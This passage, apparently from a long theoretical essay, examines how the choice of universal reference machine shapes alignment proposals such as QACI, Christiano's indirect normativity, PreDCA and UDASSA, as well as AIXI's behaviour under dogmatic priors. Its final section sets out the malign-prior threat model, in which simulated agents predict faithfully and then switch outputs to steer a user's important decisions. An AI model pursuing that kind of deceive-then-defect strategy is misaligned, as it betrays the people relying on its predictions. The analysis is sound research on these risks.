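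The next component is a string s, drawn from K⁻, which holds information that later searches can share. For example, s might describe how to read a particular laptop's memory out of the physics, so that each search only has to add a date and a range of memory addresses.

Each search looks for one string of data, or "blob", using two programs. The first, f, splits a complete state of the world into the blob and everything else. The second, g, puts them back together. K⁻ determines the pair's weight given s, so information in the programs lowers the weight only if s lacks it. The size of "everything else" does not affect the weight, but slow programs lower it.

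The two programs must also work for every other blob of the same length. An f that ignores the world and prints a stored copy of the gigabyte fails this test. A pair could still pass by reading some unrelated gigabyte and applying a stored correction, but the correction would take about eight billion bits. This would make the pair longer than one that locates the actual blob, by far more than any ordinary compiler constant could offset.

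If a pair works at several moments, QACI uses those with the most weight. Leake and Persson intend these to be the closest in time, to stop later adversaries from planting copies of the blob. To replace the question, g combines a new blob with the unchanged rest of the world and returns a state in which Alice's file contains the new text. Pairs get more weight if the altered states share more of their past with the real one.

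Three of the searches locate the question and two large sets of observations, one recorded before the question existed and one after. The fourth looks for Alice's answer in the future of the altered world. Nobody knows the answer's text in advance, so the answer carries an identifying signature of 2^31 bits (about 270 megabytes), which a deliberately slow function computes from the answer and the new question. K⁻ therefore appears five times, once for s and once for each search.

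An answer counts only if it is a piece of mathematics that evaluates to a scoring function, which assigns each available action a number from 0 to 1. QACI combines the functions from all the universes and locators, perhaps by a weighted average. Leake and Persson also consider a bargaining rule that would make it harder for scoring functions to threaten one another. The AI then takes a single action that it expects to score highly.

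Suppose a new machine lengthens the correct locator by 5 bits in every search and leaves competing locators unchanged. The searches for the observations and the question then divide the correct locator's weight by 4^15, or about a billion. If s can hold the extra material, those bits count only once, and the factor is about a thousand. The search for the answer doesn't reduce the weight further, because Leake and Persson rescale the weights of the scoring functions to sum to one for each location of the question, so that a location doesn't count for less because its answer is harder to find.

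This rescaling can also help wrong candidates. Suppose a locator finds a backup copy of the question that Alice never opens. Changing the backup doesn't change what she reads, so her answer carries the wrong signature. The only answers left are far-fetched, such as ones that f itself assembles from unrelated data. Their weight is tiny, but rescaling gives them as much influence as Alice's real answer would have had from an equally simple location.

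### When errors cancel

*a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, an earlier version of the proposal, acknowledges that details of the Turing machine encoding could dominate the result. It suggests asking the counterfactual user to compare pairs of actions instead of giving each a number. If the user prefers the same action in whichever order the pair is presented, that is some evidence of a real preference, and further symmetries of this kind might cancel the noise.

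Whether it cancels depends on the functions that the wrong locators return. Suppose the correct locator has 1 percent of the total weight, and Alice's function gives action A a score of 0.9 and action B a score of 0.1. The other 99 percent is spread over a vast number of locators that return unrelated functions, which average 0.5 for both actions. A then scores higher by 0.008. If a new machine makes the correct locator 10 bits longer in total, its share falls to about 0.001 percent. A still scores higher, provided the unrelated functions' average score for B doesn't exceed their average for A by more than about 0.000008.

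A single coherent rival is more dangerous. If it gives A 0.1 and B 0.9, whichever locator has more weight determines the action, and 5 bits change the ratio between them by a factor of about a thousand. The rival could be another person who reads a copy of the question, or a simulated agent that wants to be found. Comparing actions in pairs doesn't help, because such a rival also answers consistently.

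So the choice of machine can change which locators get the most weight in QACI. Its supporters can reply that the observations identify one place very precisely, that the signature excludes accidental answers, and that the rule about time favors the original question over later copies. Because the blobs are huge, the desired locators have a decisive lead over programs that store the data. No one has calculated their lead over locators that pick out somebody else who really has a copy, and the sketch expresses only a hope that the desired locators generally outweigh the rest.

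### Christiano's hypothetical human

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) defines a goal by what a person would conclude under ideal conditions. Christiano thought it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he didn't consider it an adequate solution to the AI control problem.

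The proposal's two main parts are H, a mathematical model of a particular person, and T, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. H can use T for as long as it needs, and might start by simulating a pleasant place to work and some colleagues. The process eventually outputs a number, which the AI tries to make as large as possible. The AI doesn't have to run the process. In the discussion of *formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano says he hopes that an AI as capable as people could reason about the likely output, since people can.

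Simplicity matters when the designers specify H. They can't write out a model of Alice's brain by hand, so they supply brain scans and define H by a brute-force search for a model that explains the data. A program that only stores the scans is about as long as the compressed data. A long recording therefore gives real models of the brain a large simplicity advantage over such a program on every ordinary machine, much as the gigabyte blob does in QACI.

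However, a short program that reproduces the scans may not be a model of Alice. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, warns that if the universe has a succinct description, the best specification of a person's behavior may consist mostly of that description. Suppose a model of Alice's brain takes a billion bits, while the laws of physics and the location of the scanner take 10,000. The second program is so much shorter that switching between machines with interpreters of a few hundred bits won't change which one is selected. But it doesn't separate Alice from her surroundings, so designers still have no H to connect to T. Christiano adds that a more powerful agent could simulate the person and control the data, and that changes to the complexity measure may fix individual problems but don't seem to solve them in general.

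The choice of machine matters more when candidate programs differ only after the recording ends. One program might model Alice accurately, while another adds a rule that she accepts the first plan that T displays. If the rule takes 30 bits, the odds are about a billion to one in favor of the accurate model. On a machine where the rule is the default and a program needs 30 bits to switch it off, the odds reverse, so the choice of machine can change which H is selected. More scans of Alice's ordinary life won't distinguish the two programs, because she will never use an unlimited computer while somebody scans her brain.

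A participant in the same discussion suggested letting the hypothetical human choose the right universal distribution. Another agreed but replied that the AI must start with principles good enough to allow later correction. The suggestion's weak point is that the initial distribution determines which hypothetical human gets to correct it. For example, a model of Alice that accepts the first plan on the screen would also accept the first distribution shown there.

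Even an encoding that leaves the goal unchanged can make it useless. One critic imagined designers who supply only a cryptographic hash of the brain scans, a short fingerprint that nobody can reverse in practice, and define H by a search that first recovers the scans from the hash. If the hash is long enough to avoid collisions, H is unchanged. We could still say that torture is probably bad by this standard, but an AI that couldn't break the hash couldn't work this out from the definition alone. The reply was that the AI could learn from people's own models of one another, or ask them. The critic doubted that an AI with limited computing power could form a usable model of a person, and pointed out that nobody knows how to give the AI a formal definition of "torture" if it asks.

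### Kosoy's precursors

Vanessa Kosoy's proposal is Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. A precursor is an agent in the AI's causal past, such as the user who switched it on. *PreDCA*, an overview of the proposal, describes the AI's goal as assisting the user by choosing policies that maximise the user's utility function. The AI must therefore find agents in a described world and work out what they want. For a program that might be an agent, Kosoy gives each utility function u a weight proportional to

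2^(−K(u)) / p(u),

where p(u) is the probability that a policy drawn at random from a fixed prior would do at least as well by u as the program's actual policy. If only one random policy in a million would keep Alice's plants as healthy as she does, the division multiplies the weight of that goal by a million. The quantity log2(1/p(u)), here about 20 bits, measures how strongly the program acts like an agent with that goal. K(u) is the price of stating the goal.

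One commenter saw a problem if the prior gives every sequence of actions the same probability. Suppose Alice makes N yes-or-no choices, and a utility function assigns 1 to doing exactly what her brain would do and 0 to anything else. Only her actual sequence scores 1, so p is 2^(−N). If a copy of her brain takes a million bits to describe, this function's weight is about 2^(N − 1,000,000).

Suppose a realistic goal takes 100,000 bits and Alice pursues it imperfectly, so that p is 2^(−0.9N) and the goal's weight is 2^(0.9N − 100,000). The realistic goal has the greater weight at first, but the brain-copying function overtakes it after nine million choices. With interpreters of 200 bits each way, changing the machine can alter the difference in length by at most 400 bits, which moves the crossover by at most 4,000 choices. The choice of machine therefore matters little here, since the wrong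 function eventually has the greater weight on every ordinary machine. The result resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's pair in which Alice values doing exactly what she does.

A simplicity prior over policies removes this problem. It gives Alice's own policy a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000), however many choices she makes. Since p can't be smaller than that, the weight of the brain-copying function stays at about 1 or below. If the realistic goal has a p of 2^(−100,020), it wins by 20 bits. But a change of machine can reverse such a small lead, because the machine now affects both K(u) and p. The simplicity prior therefore removes an error that occurs on every machine, but which goal wins can now depend on the machine.

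The choice of reference machine also affects how much weight each described world gets. In one version, the AI discards worlds that contain malign precursors and chooses its policy by a vote among the rest, weighted by their prior probabilities. A proponent of this way of extracting utility functions expects all "non-contrived" definitions to give functions similar enough that any of them would lead to a very good future. This may be true of goals with large leads, but nobody has shown how large the leads are, and the argument also needs a definition of "contrived".

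### Observers with short addresses

The proposals so far use a locator to find the right person, whereas UDASSA uses the locator's length to measure how much an observer counts. The name combines the universal distribution with the "absolute self-selection assumption", the idea that one should reason about individual moments of experience as if they were selected from all such moments. Wei Dai proposed UDASSA on a mailing list in the late 1990s, and Hal Finney later wrote short summaries of it, but Dai has since rejected it.

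In the usual picture, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes it, a program simulates a world and then uses a "claw" to extract one observer's experiences. If the world takes w bits and the claw takes l bits, the observer's weight is about 2^(−(w + l)). Carlsmith points out that nobody has shown that the shortest programs divide into these two parts. A program could interleave them, or reuse the description of the world as an address within that world.

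Most people who discuss UDASSA treat these weights as probabilities of being a particular observer. Some prefer to treat them as degrees of concern, which makes the weights part of a goal.

Suppose Alice and Bob live in the same world, which takes 300 bits to describe. On machine U, locating either of them takes another 40 bits, so each has a weight of 2^(−340). Machine V differs only in that locating Bob takes 50 bits, which lowers his weight to 2^(−350). Alice then counts 1,024 times as much as Bob, however many bits the world itself takes, because that number is the same for both. If an AI can spare either Alice one hour of headache or Bob 500 hours, it helps Bob on U, where his relief outweighs hers by 500 to 1, but helps Alice on V, where hers outweighs his by about 2 to 1.

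In Carlsmith's example, identical people are in numbered rooms, and the claw for each person contains their room number in binary. His machine uses a three-symbol alphabet, so each extra digit divides a person's weight by 3. The person in room 1 therefore counts 27 times as much as the person in room 10 (1010 in binary).

He then imagines waking once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of the other waking. The odds are 3 to 1 for room 1. A bet that wins $30 in room 1 and loses $70 in room 2 has an expected gain of $5, so he accepts it both times and loses $40 in total. If the claw numbered the rooms in decimal, 1 and 2 would have the same length and the odds would be even. The same bet would then have an expected loss of $20, so he would decline it.

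Supporters can reply that the real claw is unlikely to use door numbers. Carlsmith agrees, but says that we then have almost no idea what it does use. It might favor people who are unusually tall or who stand next to a large sign. He considers giving everyone in the same world equal weight out of ignorance, which would restore more normal behavior. But this means guessing the weights the universal distribution would assign, and it doesn't settle how to compare worlds with different numbers of people.

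The moral weight of a computer with thick wires depends on the claw, the program that locates an observer in the described world. Christiano has argued that splitting a computer two atoms thick into two computers one atom thick creates no new moral weight, because two equally simple descriptions already pointed to the thick computer, one for each layer. Carlsmith objects that this assumes a claw that selects arrangements of atoms. A claw that selects whole computers would find one candidate before the split and two afterwards. On a machine where the whole-computer claw is 10 bits shorter, it would outweigh the atom-selecting claw unless the wires were at least about a thousand atoms thick. Dai objects to the result itself, because it would give a simulated person reason to pay for thicker wires that make no difference to any experience.

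The best argument for unequal weights is that some worlds may contain infinitely many observers. Equal positive weights would then add up to an infinite total, while weights that shrink with the length of an observer's address can add up to a finite one. But a finite total only requires the weights to decline eventually. It doesn't determine which observer gets the most weight, and a different reference machine can give the most weight to any of them.

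Carlsmith is also dissatisfied with the general defense that two machines differ by only a finite amount, because a finite amount can still be huge, like the delay when a project planned for three months takes ten billion months. He sees no reason to expect a lifetime of observations to make up the difference unless somebody restricts the machines, an objection that resembles Tyler's to Legg. He is also wary of choosing a Python-like machine on the grounds that known physics seems short in Python, because a prior is supposed to come before such evidence.

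Some of the people Carlsmith spoke to accept that the choice of machine is arbitrary and treat it as a statement of what they care about. They then don't need to show that one machine is more accurate than another. This view also leaves no wrong candidates whose errors might cancel, because Alice and Bob are both real and the machine directly determines whose interests prevail. Carlsmith compares this preference to caring more about people with green hats. He says it is coherent, but that people with red hats suffer just as much.

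## Reference machines that fix an agent's behaviour in advance

The reference machine can determine what an agent does even when the agent's goal has nothing to do with program lengths. AIXI receives its reward from the environment, but its initial beliefs are a universal mixture, which depends on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter prove that some machines give so much weight to environments that punish the agent for deviating from a particular policy that it never has a reason to test whether the punishment is real.

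### AIXI and the Legg-Hutter score

AIXI's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a discount function determines how much each step's reward counts. The value of a policy π in an environment ν, written V(π, ν), is the expected discounted total reward divided by the largest possible total, so 1 means full reward at every step and 0 means none. If the discount function is zero after step m, the agent has a finite lifetime of m steps and ignores everything later.

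AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore because it follows the policy with the highest value in the mixture ξ. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.5, and AIXI assigns a 10 percent probability to an untried lever always giving 1 and 90 percent to it always giving nothing. With 100 equally weighted steps left, trying the new lever once loses 0.4 on average but adds an expected 4.95 over the remaining 99 steps, so AIXI tries it. If AIXI instead assigns a 99 percent probability to the new lever ending all reward, the expected total is at most 1 from trying it and 50 from staying with the known lever, so AIXI never tries it.

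The Legg-Hutter score averages the same values over all computable environments. According to Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Hutter surveyed about 70 informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The weighted average of π's values over the environments in ξ is just its value in ξ, so

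Υ(π) = V(π, ξ).

No policy scores exactly 0 or 1, because one computable environment always pays 1 and another always pays 0.

### The indifference prior

For an agent with a finite lifetime, Leike and Hutter build a machine on which every policy is optimal. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and the lifetime is m steps. Start with an ordinary machine U. A program for the new machine U′ consists of a string s of m bits followed by a program p for U, and

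U′(sp, a) = U(p, a xor s).

Here a is the agent's sequence of actions, and "a xor s" is the same sequence with each action flipped where s has a 1. U′ therefore runs the ordinary environment p but flips the agent's actions at those steps.

The universal prior feeds random bits to U′, so s amounts to m tosses of a fair coin. Whatever actions the agent chooses, the flips turn them into each of the 2^m possible sequences with equal probability. The agent's expected reward therefore doesn't depend on its actions. If action 1 is rewarded with probability 0.9 on U and action 0 with probability 0.2, both are rewarded with probability 0.55 on U′. The agent can't learn to predict the flips from experience, because each bit of s affects only one step and is independent of the next. All policies tie, so AIXI's tie-breaking rule determines what it does.

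Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural. It has no programs shorter than m bits, and its designer has to know the agent's lifetime. If the agent lives longer than m steps, its later actions reach the environment unflipped, and the theorem no longer applies. They compare AIXI here to a predictor with too little data for its error bound to guarantee anything.

### The dogmatic prior

Another of Leike and Hutter's constructions can control an agent with an unlimited lifetime. Choose any computable policy π, however foolish. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent does what π would do, but pays 0 forever after the first departure. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell. For a small positive number ε, define a new mixture:

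ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ.

Every environment in ξ still has a positive weight, so ξ′ is also a universal mixture. The two weights sum to less than one, but the definition allows this and it does not affect any decision.

Suppose ε is 0.01. The odds for ν, the punishing environment, against ξ start at 100 to 1, so the agent's belief in ν starts at 1/(1 + ε), or about 0.99. As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it observes, so its belief in ν never changes.

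Now compare the agent's options. Departing from π is worth 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so

value of departing ≤ 0.99 · 0 + 0.0099 · 1 < 0.01.

In general, the limit is ε/(1 + ε), which is always less than ε. Conforming is worth the same in ν as in ξ, so its value in ξ′ is simply V(π, ξ), given the history so far. Conforming is therefore the only optimal choice whenever

V(π, ξ) > ε.

The agent breaks out only when it expects almost nothing from π and has little to lose.

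For example, suppose AIXI controls the tap in Alice's garden and gets a reward of 1 on every morning when her plants are healthy. The policy π never opens the tap, and rain keeps the plants healthy on one morning in 20. Once AIXI has learned how often this happens, it expects a reward of about 0.05 from leaving the tap shut and less than 0.01 from opening it, even if watering would keep the plants healthy every day. After 10,000 mornings, it still assigns hell a probability of 0.99. Opening the tap once and receiving any reward afterwards would refute ν, but AIXI expects to lose too much by trying.

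The same machine barely harms prediction. Since ξ′ gives every string at least ε/2 times the probability that ξ gives it, switching to ξ′ adds less than 8 bits of log loss over an unlimited run. Leike and Hutter also point out that AIXI's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value. In the garden, AIXI correctly predicts that the plants will be healthy on one morning in 20, but it never learns what watering would do.

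Leike and Hutter give the example of a task with a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. If π predicts every third bit correctly and the others wrongly, its average reward is 1/3. This is far above 0.01, so AIXI follows π and does worse than random guessing, which averages 1/2. Similarly, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any slot machine with a nonzero average payout, even if another machine pays much more.

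A small enough ε brings AIXI's value as close as desired to π's value in every environment. If the agent's lifetime is finite, then for any deterministic policy, some universal mixture makes that policy the only optimal one until the lifetime ends.

An agent that has never opened the tap has no evidence for or against its belief that opening it leads to disaster. The belief could be true, but another machine would make AIXI equally sure that leaving the tap shut leads to disaster. That agent would have no evidence for its belief either, and both agents avoid the one experiment that could refute what they believe.

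The 2015 proof needs a class of environments large enough to include one that copies the whole mixture. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* removes this requirement by giving every environment a punishing twin. If ε is 0.01, 99 percent of each ordinary environment's weight moves to its twin. The twins behave like the originals while the agent conforms to the prescribed behaviour, so the rest of the argument is the same. The thesis concludes that the problem affects any Bayesian agent whose class includes environments with irreversible mistakes, if designers can choose the weights freely.

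### How far these machines are from ordinary ones

Leike and Hutter call the dogmatic machine unnatural too, but it can be very close to an ordinary machine in program length. They give upper limits for the compiler constants in both directions:

| Machine | Extra bits it needs to imitate U | Extra bits U needs to imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference, lifetime m | m | K(U) + K(m) + a constant |
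| Dogmatic, policy π | log2(1/ε), rounded up | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant |

K(U) is the length of the shortest program for U on U itself. When ε is 0.01, the dogmatic machine can imitate U with about 7 extra bits. Lowering ε to one in a million makes the agent follow π even if it expects almost no reward from doing so, and raises the number of extra bits to only 20.

In the other direction, U must contain a description of π. If π follows a million bits of rules, the interpreter is about that long, and the machine is as easy to spot as Müller's U_bad. But "never open the tap" is a very short policy, and the dogmatic machine for it may have short interpreters in both directions. A rule that accepts machines within a few hundred bits of a trusted one, which Legg considered harmless for prediction, could accept a machine that makes AIXI do nothing.

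For the indifference machine, imitation takes many extra bits in the opposite direction. The machine needs a million extra bits to imitate U over a lifetime of a million steps, because every program must start with a million zeros to leave the actions unflipped. But U needs only a description of itself and of the number m to imitate the indifference machine. A rule that checked only whether U can imitate the new machine with few extra bits would therefore accept it.

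*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds a case in which program lengths provide no information. The case concerns AIXItl, Hutter's computable approximation to AIXI, which searches for programs that output actions and an estimate of expected reward. AIXItl accepts a program only if it finds a proof, no longer than a fixed limit, that the program's estimate is never too high. It then follows the accepted program with the highest estimate.

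The thesis builds a machine that spends k steps at time k searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, a standard formal theory of the whole numbers. If it found one, it would output 2, an impossible value. Otherwise it behaves exactly like U. If the theory is consistent, the search never succeeds, so both machines give the same output on every input. But proving that any program is acceptable would require proving that the search never succeeds, and by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. AIXItl therefore accepts no programs and takes no actions. Every string has the same complexity on both machines, so comparing program lengths cannot identify the bad one. The problem comes from how designers describe the machine to the proof system.

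### Rankings that depend on the machine

Dogmatic priors also undermine the Legg-Hutter score. If an ordinary machine defines the score, some computable policy scores close to the minimum, for instance by following a table that lists the first actions of a reward-minimising agent. AIXI running on a dogmatic machine built for that policy imitates it, and so also scores near the minimum.

Changing the reference machine used for scoring can also lower AIXI's score without changing AIXI itself. If this machine gives 99 percent of the weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell, where reward is always zero, and every other first action leads to full reward forever, AIXI scores at most 0.01. Any policy that starts differently scores at least 0.99. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes more generally that a suitable reference machine can make every agent's score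 depend almost entirely on a single chosen environment.

Finally, any computable policy can score close to the maximum on some reference machine. On the dogmatic machine for "do nothing", AIXI has the highest score by definition and behaves almost exactly like an agent that does nothing, so that agent also scores close to the maximum.

A criterion that used no weights would avoid this dependence on the machine. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class includes all computable environments. To beat a policy π, another policy must act differently from π after some history. The class includes an environment that reproduces this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent's next action is the one π would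 take, and 0 forever if it isn't. The other policy does worse than π there, so it doesn't do at least as well in every environment. This environment is computable even if π isn't, because it only has to store one finite history and one action.

Researchers still use the score as a definition of intelligence. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Legg and Hutter, use it to place human-level AI and superintelligence on one scale, with AIXI at the top. They say they don't use the score literally, and they note that the choice of machine may matter in practice "beyond a theoretical nuisance". As a possible remedy, they suggest training a predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible. This could correct a dogmatic belief, but only if some of the data show what happens when an agent departs from the dogma.

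Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, suggest that sensitivity to the reference machine could be an advantage, since there are many kinds of intelligence. For example, a machine on which chess environments have the shortest programs would give a measure of chess intelligence. This is reasonable for a test with a stated purpose, but it means giving up a single ranking for every purpose. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* accordingly describes AIXI as a relative theory of intelligence.

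### Short horizons and worlds without traps

Dogmatic priors don't work on every agent. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI succeeds at predicting sequences if it cares only about the next reward. If π is the earlier policy that gets every third bit right, an agent with a long horizon puts up with the wrong guesses because it expects more reward later. An agent with a horizon of one step eventually learns that π will earn it nothing on certain bits, so it has nothing to lose by trying the other answer on those bits. When it does, it receives a reward and learns that deviating from π doesn't lead to hell. But an agent this short-sighted can't do anything that requires planning.

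Another exception is the class of ergodic environments, in which the agent can always get back to any situation, whatever it has done. If AIXI's mixture contains only ergodic environments with finitely many states, and the agent looks further and further ahead as it ages, its value converges to the best possible. This happens because exploring everything takes a fixed number of steps, which eventually becomes a negligible part of the future that the agent takes into account.

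*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* stresses that both conditions matter. If the agent always looks the same distance ahead, a punishment that lasts longer than that is as bad as a permanent one, so a dogmatic prior can control the agent again. The agent's beliefs must also exclude hell from the start, even if the real world is ergodic. But an agent with such beliefs doesn't expect irreversible damage, which would be a serious mistake where such damage is possible.

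### Adding exploration

A better reference machine wouldn't solve the whole problem. Laurent Orseau proved that, whichever universal mixture AIXI uses, it fails to approach the best possible value in some computable environment. *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of such agents, explains that the agent eventually decides its current policy is good enough and that further exploration isn't worth the reward it expects to lose, so it doesn't find out if the environment later offers something better.

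Lattimore's BayesExp avoids this by exploring whenever it expects to learn enough, even if exploring reduces its reward. Thompson sampling draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts as if that environment were the real one for as many steps as it looks ahead, and then draws again. With a dogmatic prior and an ε of 0.01, about one draw in 100 is an environment without the added punishment. If the agent looks 20 steps ahead, it will make such a draw about once every 2,000 steps, and it may then open the tap and discover that no punishment follows.

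*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that the expected gap between Thompson sampling's value and the best value still available shrinks to zero in every environment of the class. But the agent would open the tap just as readily in a world where doing so really led to hell. An agent has to enter every trap to find the best policy in every environment, since any trap might contain something valuable. The thesis's summary, suggested by Toby Ord, is that an agent either gets caught in a trap or isn't asymptotically optimal.

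The simplest case has two doors, one leading to full reward forever and the other to none. If the agent has no information about which is which, no strategy can guarantee a good result. The thesis gets a stronger guarantee by assuming that the agent can recover from its mistakes, meaning that the effect of early mistakes on the reward it can still earn fades over time. If the discount function is also well behaved, Thompson sampling's average loss per step goes to zero. The recovery assumption is about the world, so no choice of reference machine can make it true.

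Legg and Veness had earlier expected AIXI to score well on any machine if it could train on sample environments before the test. But if AIXI chooses the actions during training, the training only lengthens its history, and AIXI can keep its dogmatic belief by conforming to π throughout. If someone else acts and AIXI observes the results, a single rewarded departure from π refutes the belief that departures lead to hell. The thesis makes a similar point about Bayesian agents in general, which can learn enough to act well if another policy does the exploring. When departures really are dangerous, this requires someone else to take the risk.

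### Symmetry between reward and punishment

Leike and Hutter ask what other properties a good reference machine should have, and Alexander and Hutter propose that it should treat rewards and punishments alike. They allow rewards from −1 to 1 and define a dual for each environment and each agent. The dual of an environment pays −r wherever the original pays r, and the dual of an agent acts as the original would if it mistook rewards for punishments. Writing π* and μ* for the duals of an agent π and an environment μ, they prove that

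V(π*, μ*) = −V(π, μ).

A machine is symmetric if every environment has the same complexity as its dual. Legg and Veness had already achieved this in a practical version of the score by letting the first bit of each program determine whether to reverse the rewards. Alexander and Hutter generalise this by starting every program with the keyword POS or NEG. POS runs the rest of the program normally, while NEG runs it with the sign of every reward reversed in both the history it receives and its output. Each environment's dual therefore has an equally short program.

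To reverse the rewards, the machine must find where the program ends and the history begins. Alexander and Hutter therefore require a suffix-free encoding, in which no code is the ending of another.

On a symmetric machine, an agent and its dual have opposite scores. An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, so it scores 0, halfway between the best and worst scores. Such an agent loses in the dual of an environment whatever it earns by luck in the original. Without symmetry, one could give most of the weight to an environment where every agent earns 1, and even the worst agent would have a positive score. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) proves the converse, that if every agent that is its own dual scores 0, then every agent and its dual have opposite scores.

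Symmetry therefore prevents "do nothing" from ranking above halfway, but it doesn't prevent dogmatic beliefs. Let π be a policy that ignores rewards, and consider an environment that copies a symmetric mixture while the agent follows π. Once the agent departs from π, the environment gives a reward of −1 forever if the first reward was positive and 1 forever if it was negative. Reversing every reward leaves this environment unchanged, so a symmetric machine can give it 99 percent of the weight. If the first reward is positive, AIXI expects at most about −0.98 from any departure, so it will follow π even if it expects only −0.9 from doing so.

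Alexander and Hutter suggest a similar symmetry between actions, under which relabeling the actions doesn't change an environment's complexity. This rules out a machine that favors one particular action, but it doesn't rule out a threat to punish the agent for ever deviating from its first action, because that threat is the same under every relabeling.

Such loopholes are possible because blending any universal mixture with any computable environment produces another universal mixture. Young concludes that if some class of machines is especially suitable for induction, it can't allow arbitrary weights. Symmetry requires certain weights to be equal but doesn't limit how much weight a threat can have.

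## Programs in the prior that try to influence its user

Müller's U_bad and the dogmatic machines give bad results because somebody deliberately built the bias into them. Even without deliberate bias, a machine may give a lot of weight to malign hypotheses, which are programs that predict well because they contain agents who want to influence whoever uses the prior. Christiano made this argument in 2016, and Xu (2020) expanded it in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

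### How agents could get into a prediction

Suppose Alice's AI conditions the universal prior on a long recording from a camera and asks what the camera will show next. The direct hypothesis is a program that simulates our universe and reads out the data at the camera. A malign hypothesis arrives at the same recording by a longer story, though not necessarily by a longer program:

1. A universe with simple laws can have a very short program, and the prior doesn't penalize running time. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton with a tiny rule and very complex behavior.
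2. If such a universe runs for long enough, intelligent agents may evolve in it and gradually take control of their surroundings.
3. The agents work out their own physics and see that it is simple. They conclude that programs simulating their universe have weight in the universal prior, so they could affect anyone elsewhere who bases decisions on it.
4. Such a program also needs a rule for reading output from the universe, such as recording one cell at fixed intervals. The agents can't see which rule applies, but they can estimate which rules are short and control the cells that those rules read.
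5. They simulate other universes, look for people who use the prior to make important decisions, and output the data those people have seen. The program now fits Alice's recording as well as the direct hypothesis does.
6. When an important decision comes up, they change the output to get the result they want.

One objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then switches must be longer than one that never switches. Xu replies that the agents inside the program choose to switch, so the switch itself adds no bits to the program's length. If only one in a thousand such civilizations makes that choice, specifying one that does adds about 10 bits.

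Agents with opposite aims would not necessarily cancel one another out. A program's weight falls exponentially with its length, so a single simple universe may have most of the influence. Even 100 equally influential groups could agree that each will act with a probability of 1 percent, so that in most cases where any group acts, only one does.

### The advantage in bits

Both hypotheses fit the recording, so their weights depend only on length. Let D be the length of the direct program. Let E be the number of bits needed for the agents' universe and the reading rule, plus the cost of any odds against the agents taking part. Finally, let q be the share of their output that the agents devote to Alice's recording. The malign hypothesis has more weight if

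E + log2(1/q) < D.

This inequality and the calculations based on it are original, except where the text names a source.

Xu estimates that the Game of Life takes 6 bytes, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life 8 bytes, and a reading rule 2 bytes, for a total E of 16 bytes, or 128 bits. The 8 bytes come from his guess that an 8-by-8 square of cells is enough. His full range for the total is 10 to 1,000 bytes.

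Suppose the direct program takes 500 bits, 300 for our universe and 200 to find the camera. If the agents knew nothing about which data matter, they might give Alice's recording a share of 2^(−500), and the malign hypothesis would take 128 bits more than the direct program. To outweigh the direct program, the agents have to save more than 128 bits by ignoring data that nobody uses.

Xu suggests that perhaps one universe in a million to one in a billion uses a reference machine on which the agents' universe has a short program, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. By concentrating on those cases, the agents save 30 to 40 bits, which is far too little.

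The rest has to come from the bits needed to locate the user. Wyeth (2025), who had been skeptical of the argument, explains in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* why this might take many bits. Nothing in the universal prior restricts its data to those from a computer or a robot. They could come from the inside of a star, so the direct program must use bits to point to a sensor. The agents care only about decision-makers, so the malign hypothesis can omit most of those bits. If one location in 10^30, weighted by the prior, has a sensor that anybody relies on, the malign hypothesis saves another 100 bits and then leads by about 2 to 12 bits.

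A program could also get these savings without any agents, by searching simulated universes for data on which important decisions depend. A program that relies on agents must be shorter than this one too. In an online exchange with Christiano, one critic estimated that relying on agents takes about 96 bits and searching directly takes about 30. Christiano thought it extremely likely that agents could create a signal that is easier for a program to find than an important decision. Neither could measure these lengths.

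### What a different machine changes

The Game of Life takes 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes in the languages Xu lists. The shortest and longest versions differ by 720 bits, which changes the program's weight by a factor of about 10^217. He uses the smallest number because agents can concentrate on users whose machines give them more weight.

These civilizations don't need to guess Alice's machine to predict her camera, since the recording is the same string on every machine. They need to know the machine only to judge whether it gives their program enough weight to make influencing her worth the effort. An unusual machine may therefore deter one civilization and attract another whose universe happens to have a short description on it.

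Making the machine awkward to program doesn't necessarily help either. Xu imagines python^10, a version of Python that requires every letter and digit outside quotation marks to appear ten times in a row. A program with 1,000 letters then takes 10,000 characters. But Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as code, so the same program fits in about 1,044 characters. Almost every short program in python^10 is an ordinary Python program inside exec. Similarly, on a machine where predicting directly takes a long program, a shorter program could simulate a universe whose agents make good predictions.

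Some changes of machine have no effect on the contest. In a version by Wei Dai that Wyeth quotes, the users live in a universe called Predictoria and the agents in Adversaria, which has the same laws of physics but a different starting state. The lengths of the two programs are

- K(laws) + K(Predictoria's start) + K(pointer to the planet),
- K(laws) + K(Adversaria's start) + K(pointer to one simulation).

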